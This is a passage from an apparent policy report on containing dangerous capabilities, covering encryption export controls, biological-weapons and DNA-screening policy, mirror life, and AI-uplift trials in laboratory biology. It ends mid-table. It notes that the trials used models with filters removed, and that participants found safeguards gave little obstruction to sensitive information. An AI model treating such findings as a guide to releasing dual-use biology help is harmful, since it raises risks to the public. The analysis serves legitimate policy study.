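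The government also tried to let strong encryption spread while keeping the ability to decrypt it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts and deposited with two federal agencies, one part with each, an arrangement called *key escrow*. During a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's key. Police with legal authority could collect both parts, rebuild the chip's key and decrypt the call.

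In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the chip checked this block with a code of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks, about 65,536 on average, until one passed the check, and then talk securely without giving the police a usable key. Lack of demand was a larger problem. Businesses might want a spare key to their stored files, but the National Research Council found that hardly anyone needs one for a conversation that is already over. It also expected that people with something to hide would avoid escrowed products. Few people outside government bought the phones.

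### Why the controls gave way

The permitted keys soon became embarrassingly weak. Anyone could check this by taking an encrypted message and trying keys until one worked.

| Date | Key length | Who searched, and with what | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez in France, about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | An MIT undergraduate, one $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
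| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers lending the idle time of tens of thousands of computers | Under 5 months |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and a network of volunteers | 22 hours |

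In 1996 the student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every 40-bit key would have taken 15 days and trying every 56-bit key about 2,700 years. This is partly why the National Research Council judged that year that DES, which uses 56-bit keys, would be good enough for most uses for another decade, with only the best-funded organizations able to search its keys. A civil liberties group built a machine that could do so two years later. The committee had allowed for computers doubling in speed every 18 months, but purpose-built chips were far faster at testing keys than general-purpose computers.

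Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading abroad without government permission. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether he had exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. From 1992 PGP encrypted messages with IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys, so the most protective part of the American program had come from Europe. In 1997 supporters exported the source code of a newer version as printed books, which volunteers abroad scanned back into a working program.

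The rules were also vulnerable in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written, and sued in 1995 when the government told him he needed a license. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The case therefore set no binding precedent, though the prospect of losing it gave officials a reason to loosen the rules.

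American companies also faced foreign competition. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries in an earlier survey in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. The survey also describes the German company Brokat, which grew from almost nothing to half of the European market for Internet banking software in about four years because it could offer banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers had.

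Product counts are weak evidence that foreigners were well protected. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, partly paid for the survey. When the National Research Council looked at an earlier version of the data, the surveyors had brochures for every foreign product but copies of fewer than 10 percent. Several brochures described serious flaws, and one British product accepted a key of a single character. However, the council's committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

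The committee recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them, and making 56-bit DES easy to export. Within months, at the end of 1996, the government transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports for two years, on condition that companies worked on products with recoverable keys. Volunteers broke 56-bit encryption about six months later. Congress considered several bills to relax the controls more but took no further action on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

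The large change came from the executive branch, which announced it in September 1999 and published the rules on January 14, 2000. Ordinary customers in most countries could now buy strong American encryption. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, collected reports on exports, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern.

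### The case for the controls

The controls had more effect than the story of PGP suggests. The National Research Council's committee wanted to relax the controls, but it agreed with their supporters that they had slowed the use of encryption around the world. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general software. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption.

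This mattered because most people use whatever protection comes with their software. A motivated person could download PGP, but most offices wanted a word processor or browser from a well-known company that offered support. The controls therefore had little effect on governments, which often designed their own ciphers, and mainly kept strong encryption from people who would have used it only if it was on by default. Bulk interception depends on these people's messages, so an agency that searches large volumes of unencrypted traffic might gain more from weak defaults than from denying strong ciphers to a few determined targets.

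The size of the delay is hard to estimate. The committee pointed out that Americans didn't use encryption much either, although no law stopped them from buying it. The controls were partly responsible for that, because American vendors made about half their sales abroad and many built one weak product for both markets. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but the downloadable version, which was much more popular, had to be weak enough for export. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default, and American customers had to replace that part to get stronger encryption.

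Low demand slowed the spread of encryption at least as much as the export controls did. Strong encryption became freely exportable in 2000, but according to Mozilla, its Firefox browser did not load more than half of web pages over encrypted connections until January 2017. If the controls had been the main obstacle, web traffic should have become encrypted soon after they ended. The controls probably delayed strong encryption by default by several years, but cost, inconvenience and indifference would have kept most traffic unencrypted during that time anyway.

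### How police and intelligence agencies adapted

The National Research Council wanted to keep some controls to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust, which is the same reasoning as Toner's adaptation buffer. It suggested that the government use the time to help agencies develop new technical skills and to encourage phone companies to encrypt the radio link between a mobile phone and the network. This encryption would stop eavesdroppers with radio receivers, but the company could still give police the conversation from its own equipment.

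Police have mostly adapted by going around encryption. A 1994 law already required phone companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority could tap them. In 1999 the FBI secretly installed a device on the computer of a suspect, Nicodemo Scarfo, that recorded the password protecting his PGP files. Police also obtained emails and files that service providers stored in readable form, and records of who had contacted whom, which encryption often leaves visible.

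Since 2001, the US courts have published annual figures on wiretaps that encountered encryption. Until 2012, they reported no cases in which encryption stopped investigators from reading what they had intercepted. That year they reported four. These figures probably understate the problem, because police may not request wiretaps they expect to be useless. But the figures suggest that the collapse in police access that officials predicted in the 1990s did not happen in the decade after the controls ended.

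The NSA found ways around encryption too, some of which weakened everyone's security. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked in 2013 described a program that spent about $250 million a year, partly on influencing the design of commercial products so that the agency could read their traffic. Like a 40-bit limit, a hidden weakness makes encryption easier to break, but customers don't know about it. In a history for the NSA, Bomgardner concludes that the agency kept doing its job successfully after public-key cryptography spread. The agency has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the leaked documents support it.

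### Export-grade keys after the policy ended

Web browsers and servers begin each secure connection by agreeing on a cipher. In the 1990s, engineers added weak "export-grade" options to this process so that American software could legally connect to software abroad. Many programs kept these options after the law changed in 2000, because they seemed harmless and removing them might break connections to older computers.

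In 2015 researchers discovered two attacks that exploited the export-grade encryption remaining in web software. In both, an attacker who can alter traffic between a browser and a server makes them use an export-grade key of 512 bits, then breaks the key. One attack, FREAK, relied on browser bugs that caused browsers to accept a weak RSA key they had not requested. By then anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key within hours using about $100 of rented computing. When the researchers announced FREAK in March, scans by the University of Michigan found that about 26 percent of all web servers offering secure connections, and about 37 percent of those with certificates that browsers trusted, would accept export-grade RSA keys.

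The other attack, Logjam, targeted the Diffie-Hellman key exchange and exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. David Adrian and colleagues, who discovered it, found that 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Most of these servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a single week of calculation on that prime, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each.

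Software companies quickly patched the browsers, and nobody has shown that criminals used either attack widely. Still, a rule that officials meant as a temporary compromise left millions of servers exposed 15 years after it ended, including servers in the country it was meant to protect. Old encryption options remain supported because so many machines have to change together, which also slows today's move to ciphers that can withstand quantum computers.

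### How far the comparison reaches

Critics of restrictions on AI often cite this history. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the encryption controls as one warning against extraordinary government intervention in new technology. They point out that encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce after the government retreated. They prefer investing in resilience but accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

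The comparison is weakest on who benefits from the capability. Encryption mainly protects its user. A criminal can use a strong cipher to hide a crime but not to break into a hospital's computers, whereas a criminal with a capable hacking model might be able to break in. The US government withheld encryption from companies and individuals, who needed it for defense, to preserve its own access to information. This record is good evidence that containment can weaken defenders, but much weaker evidence about containing a tool for attack. The export controls that governments later placed on intrusion software are closer to that case.

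Defenders can also use a hacking model to find and repair their own flaws, so restricting it can hurt them. The export rules exempted banks and the foreign offices of American companies, which left mostly ordinary customers with weak keys. Project Glasswing likewise began with a few major technology companies. In Commey's model, withholding access can delay ordinary defenders longer than sophisticated attackers. The export controls had roughly that effect, since major powers had their own ciphers while foreign businesses bought 40-bit software.

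The timing also differs. Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA had published their methods years before most of the fights over exports, so the controls were meant to contain products built on public knowledge. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model is more like GCHQ in 1973, because it has something that outsiders lack but may soon find. The secrecy intervals are therefore a better guide to its situation than the fate of the export rules, but they come from a field with few researchers and little money. AI has many researchers and a lot of money, and its measured gaps are months long.

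The National Research Council judged that the controls had been reasonably effective for encryption hardware, which customs officers could inspect like other munitions. They worked much less well for software, because anyone who took one copy abroad could make any number of others. A strong cipher also ran on any office computer, so in the 1990s the government could not limit access by controlling specialized hardware, as it can with AI chips.

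## Restricting materials and skills: the record on biological weapons

Unlike a strong cipher, a biological weapon requires a dangerous pathogen or toxin, equipment to produce it, and people with the skills to make it. Governments can therefore try to restrict each of these, and some restrictions have worked for much longer than others.

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 1972, bans the weapons outright. Most other controls apply to a single layer.

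| Layer | Main control | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathogen samples | US select agent rules and similar laws elsewhere | In force; the US list has about 60 pathogens and toxins |
| Equipment | Export lists of the Australia Group | In force in 42 countries and the European Union; China and Russia are not members |
| Published findings | Conditions on research funding, and reviews by journals | US policy on the riskiest research uncertain since May 2025 |
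| DNA made to order | Screening of orders and customers | New US policy, in full force from October 2027, for buyers with federal funding |
| Hands-on skill | No general control | Spreads mainly through training and practice |

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and nearly every country has joined it. Members may not develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons, or help anyone else to do so. The treaty does not provide for inspections. Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that governments created a monitoring system for chemical weapons but not for biological ones because they thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield.

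The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own weapons program at about the same time. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a violation but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

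A superpower already had the samples, equipment and scientists, so only the convention could have stopped it, and nobody was checking whether it complied. Still, Trager argues that the convention probably reduced the role of these weapons in world affairs. Scientists could not openly admit to working on them, and in recent years only Syria has claimed to have any. He concedes that nobody can know what states would have built without the convention. If he is right, it also slowed the spread of skill, because fewer weapons programs meant fewer people with experience of the work.

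After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments worried about its weapons scientists. In 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened a center in Moscow that paid them to do civilian research. It was one of the few attempts to directly keep weapons skills from spreading.

Efforts to add verification to the treaty have moved slowly. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the subject returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the treaty's members set up a working group. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had settled, or nearly settled, 93.5 percent of their draft text by the group's August 2026 session. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process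 risks imploding". The group's next session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, and the group's mandate then expires.

Even an agreement among the treaty's members would not provide for inspectors. CBW Events (2026) describes a clear consensus in an earlier report that the treaty's 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification. More than 50 years after the treaty opened for signature, its members are still negotiating what that discussion would cover.

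### A wealthy sect that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had money, its own buildings and several members with scientific training. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried repeatedly to make and release botulinum toxin and anthrax, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone. The anthrax turned out to be a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The sect had more success with chemical weapons, killing 13 people and injuring thousands in a nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

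Limited access to samples and a lack of skill both seem to have been barriers. The sect used a strain that could not do what it wanted, and its members lacked the experience to notice. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They found that the biologist in charge had trained in virology and knew little about the bacteria he was trying to use, and concluded that chemical weapons were easier than biological ones for a group like this. The barriers held for about five years until the police broke up the program, so we can't tell from this case how much longer they would have lasted.

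Restrictions on materials and skills would be much less of an obstacle to an insider. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. He died before any trial, and an independent scientific panel later found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had legal access to the anthrax and equipment, and the skill to use them.

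The US select agent rules are meant to stop both outsiders who seek dangerous pathogens and insiders who already work with them. Congress first ordered the rules in 1996, after a man with extremist ties bought plague bacteria, and strengthened them after the anthrax letters. A laboratory that holds a listed pathogen or toxin must register, accept inspections and report any loss, and its staff must pass an FBI background check. The rules make samples harder to obtain but do little about an employee who passes the check and later becomes dangerous.

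The Australia Group coordinates export controls on both samples and equipment. It formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and it later added biological items to its lists. Each member licenses its own companies' exports of the listed goods. Breweries, vaccine plants and drug companies need much of the same equipment, which makes exports hard to restrict. The lists can slow a state that wants to build a large weapons plant with imports, as Iraq did in the 1980s, but they have little effect on a small group that needs only a modest laboratory.

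### When a sequence can replace a sample

Extinction once looked like the most secure form of containment, because a virus that no longer exists cannot be stolen. The influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919 was unavailable for most of the twentieth century. Jeffery Taubenberger's team at a US military pathology institute then sequenced its genes from victims' preserved tissue, publishing the first fragments in 1997 and the last of the sequence in October 2005. That same month, Terrence Tumpey and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that they had reconstructed the live virus.

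The 1918 influenza virus was unavailable for more than 80 years, until researchers reconstructed it about eight years after the first fragments of its genetic sequence were published. A government advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the papers beforehand and supported publication because the work would help scientists understand what makes an influenza pandemic deadly. Officials put the reconstructed virus on the select agent list, which controls existing samples, but the sequence is public and nobody can withdraw it.

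No one is known to have misused the 1918 influenza virus's sequence in the two decades since its publication. This may be because few people have the skill to rebuild the virus, but it may also be because few of those people want to do harm, or because many people have some immunity from exposure to later influenza viruses that descend from it. The record is therefore only weak evidence that the skill barrier is strong.

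Vaccination eradicated smallpox by 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus. In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in PLOS ONE that they had made horsepox, a related virus not known to harm people, from DNA ordered from a company. Their work raised the concern that someone could make smallpox the same way, without access to either laboratory's stock. The work took about half a year and cost roughly $100,000. They wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and Lederman's drug company paid for the research.

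Critics said the paper showed that guarding the last official samples could no longer guarantee the end of smallpox. A committee that advises the World Health Organization (WHO) on smallpox research had already discussed the project, and its report said the work had not required exceptional skill, money or time. The work may be harder than that suggests, since Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades and might have found easy what others would not. Here too, people no longer needed a physical sample, but they still needed skill and companies willing to make the DNA.

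Adaptation also limits the danger from smallpox. Several countries hold stocks of vaccine, and in 2018 the United States approved a drug to treat the disease. Governments had paid for these preparations for years in case someone still had the virus.

### Screening orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders works as a choke point because most laboratories buy long stretches of DNA instead of making them. Suppliers can also check who the customer is. In 2009, several large suppliers formed a consortium whose members agreed to screen orders, before the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

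*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy changes that followed. Officials revised the guidance in 2023 and then made screening a condition of research funding. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set out what suppliers should do. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, which left suppliers and laboratories uncertain about which requirements would apply. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a letter of June 3, 2026, in which researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening.

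The replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. These machines must generally block a job unless an approved screener has authorized it. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation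 can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 17 years after the first guidance. It does not cover private companies and individuals who take no federal money, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. According to the policy, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip screening. NTI wants Congress to require every supplier to screen, and bills in both chambers would partly do this.

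Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also looks at government work on screening in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The rules would not reach suppliers with no interest in the American market.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 goals for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, that stop short of full coverage. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a supplier chosen at random would stop a dangerous order about 72 percent of the time. An attacker would not choose at random, so the goals also include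 keeping it unclear which suppliers might let an order through. The remaining goal is for honest customers to still get DNA cheaply and easily.

### Published findings and paused research

Governments have had the least success in restricting knowledge. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had each produced a version of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between people. That December the US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that journals publish the results without the details of the methods.

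This was the board's first recommendation of that kind, and it lasted about three months. There was no lawful and practical way to give the missing details to the health officials and researchers who needed them while withholding them from everyone else. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export license before sending his paper to the journal, and he did so under protest. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, about half a year after the original recommendation.

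Researchers also agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the moratorium lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous pathogens at US government laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a new review process. The pause stopped some federally funded American projects, but it did not bind private funders or other governments, and it could not affect results that journals had already published.

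The May 2025 order that called for new DNA screening rules also called for the US government to replace its policy on risky pathogen research within 120 days. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the government had done so, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress.

Pausing an experiment can delay a finding, but once the finding is public, the delay ends for everyone who can read it. Cryptography stayed secret for years partly because the people who knew about it worked for a few agencies. Academic biologists work in many countries and build their careers on publication, so a government has much less control over what they disclose.

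### How slowly skill spreads

Biologists often call the remaining barrier *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by doing a task and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship. A beginner may fail even with a complete written method, because they can't tell when something looks wrong.

When Soviet officials set up a new anthrax plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, they sent experienced staff from Sverdlovsk as well as written instructions, but the plant still took years to reach production. Aum Shinrikyo had access to the scientific literature but could not use it. Evans's team took only half a year to synthesize horsepox virus, but it had decades of experience. In each case, experience seems to have mattered more than written information.

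This evidence is limited because it comes from a few programs that differed in many other ways, and it would not include secret successes. The barrier may also be weakening. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded it. A video, for example, can show what a written method leaves out. AI could erode it faster, since a model can answer questions, analyze a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to try next.

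### Trials of AI at the bench

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests of laboratory knowledge. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These tests did not measure whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work, and the earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

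Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers used models without the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

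For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks based on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
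| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 12.0% without AI rising to 27.0% with it | |
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core tasks | 18.8% without AI rising to 40.4% with it | |

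AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. But the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect or greatly increasing it.

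The trial was too small, given how hard the tasks proved. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, about 12 percent of the AI group would have finished, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting that. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These forecasters were also too optimistic about beginners in general.

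Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that people needed to see the work done. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although experts had expected this to depend on a mentor. Some tacit laboratory skills may therefore be easier to learn alone than biologists believed.

Bad advice also explains some of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to reexamine one of the core tasks, assembling DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41 percent). If all 60 people who requested materials had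 started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory, but it suggests that better advice alone could have helped noticeably. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in the advice.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with biology work that can be done on a computer. They gave 57 beginners difficult problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were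 not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90 percent of the participants said safeguards had caused them little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

Together, the trials suggest that by mid-2025 AI had greatly reduced the knowledge barrier but only slightly reduced the skill barrier. They are weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models have improved a great deal, people have more practice with them, and the owner of an open-weight copy can remove any filters. A real attempt would also require obtaining a laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied, and joining the separate tasks into one project, which their participants never had to do. The participants were beginners, and a person with some training might gain more from the same advice.

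### Defenses and how fast they arrive

The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly society can respond to a new pathogen when it makes a great effort. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on January 11, 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer 65 days later. The United Kingdom authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2, 326 days after the sequence was published. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps, took about four years.

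Much of the work was already done, because researchers had spent decades on the mRNA method behind both vaccines and had studied related viruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. The US government also spent more than $10 billion to develop vaccines and buy doses, much of it before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Despite authorization, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

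In 2021 the Group of Seven took up the *100 Days Mission*, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8 million deaths by the end of 2021. The plan depends on doing most of the work beforehand, with prototype vaccines for each important virus family, standing clinical trial networks and factories that can switch production quickly.

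In 2025 Uganda began a vaccine trial four days after declaring an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, because researchers already had a candidate vaccine and a plan for testing it. In the same year Moderna opened a plant in England that could make up to 250 million vaccine doses a year in a pandemic. Money has been harder to find. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which leads much of the vaccine work, asked governments and foundations for $3.5 billion in 2022 and raised about $1.5 billion at its main conference. In August 2025 the US government wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

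Vaccine development can start only after someone notices the pathogen. Health agencies can test sewage for known viruses, and newer methods that read all the genetic material in a sample can also detect pathogens nobody was looking for. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the CDC's sewage monitoring from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from a Harvard project, treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in biological monitoring, and it plans for continuous monitoring.

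Protective equipment works even when nobody has identified the pathogen, because a good respirator filters the air regardless of what is in it. Reusable respirators last for years, so governments can buy them well in advance, but they often haven't. In early 2020, American officials estimated that health workers might need 3.5 billion masks in a severe pandemic, and the national stockpile held about 1 percent of that.

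Cleaner indoor air works in a similar way, and it protects people who take no action themselves. Engineers often estimate its effect with the Wells-Riley equation, in which the chance that a person in a room becomes infected is

1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q).

I is the number of infectious people in the room, q is the rate at which each of them gives off infectious doses, p is how much air a person breathes each hour, t is the time in hours and Q is the supply of clean air. If these values give an exponent of 0.5, the risk is 39 percent. Doubling the supply of clean air cuts the risk to 22 percent, and quadrupling it cuts the risk to 12 percent. The equation assumes the air in the room mixes evenly, so it is less reliable for people standing face to face.

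In 2023 ASHRAE, an American society of building engineers, published a standard for how much clean air different rooms need during an outbreak. A building can meet it with ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light. The standard is voluntary unless a government adopts it, and refitting buildings takes years.

### A capability that nobody has yet

*Mirror life* is the hardest case for adaptation. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. It builds proteins from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains that some scientists fear such a bacterium because it might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognize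 the usual forms.

Nobody has made a mirror cell. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward mirror cells, called in *Science* for nobody to try. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that the group warned of an existential risk to humanity. Several signatories wrote in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, published in *The Scientist*, that many breakthroughs would not have happened without the freedom to do research, but that this line of work should stop.

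The case for total containment rests on the weakness of the defenses. In slides presented at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, scientists accepted that drugs or vaccines against mirror bacteria may be possible. But they argued that distributing them worldwide during a pandemic would be extremely difficult, and that no medicine could plausibly protect plants, animals and ecosystems. Stockpiles and clean air might protect some people for a while, but they would not protect crops. If that is right, a longer buffer would not be enough, because no defense would be ready when it ended.

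Containment would also sacrifice unusually little, since mirror bacteria have no known use that would justify the danger. Individual mirror molecules are useful, however, because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make some drugs last longer. It is therefore hard to decide where a ban should begin. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists mirror genomes and mirror sets of proteins among the possible precursors. A ban that started too early would stop useful chemistry, but if it started too late, researchers could already be a short step from making the organism. NTI wants scientists and security experts to agree on which advances would bring mirror organisms uncomfortably close, and to set limits before anyone reaches them.

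The present barriers to building a mirror cell are knowledge and skill. BBC Science Focus reports that technical problems still make it impossible, but that the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing. Laboratories have already built some of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. The board expects further progress to reduce the cost and complexity, so that more actors could attempt it.

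Nobody can steal or release an organism that doesn't exist, so an actor can get one only by developing it, which is probably the slowest route in Commey's model. Once one laboratory succeeded, the other routes would open. Stopping the first attempt is therefore much more valuable here than it was for H5N1, where two teams had finished their experiments before the argument began.

Scientists' restraint has held so far. In an essay in Think Global Health, several of the scientists involved say they know of nobody who now has the long-term goal of creating mirror life. After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. But the essay argues that self-restraint is not enough, because it would be hard to stop a determined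 person once the technology became feasible.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an international affairs think tank, proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, followed by regulation of the technologies that would make mirror bacteria possible. Funders can act on the code and commitments immediately. Regulation would have to work in many countries, and the United States alone took 16 years to bring its DNA screening policy to its present, partial form.

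## Adapting after disclosure: software flaws and their repair

Software makers repair thousands of newly found flaws every year, so they have had far more practice at using a buffer than the people who plan for pandemics. Their routine is called *coordinated disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, sets a deadline, and keeps the details secret while the maker writes and publishes a fix. Users' safety then depends on how quickly they install it.

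### The deadline

Finders often used to let the maker decide when the public learned of a flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains that under this arrangement many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now sets a deadline for disclosure, as does CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from finders to makers.

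| | Project Zero | CERT/CC |
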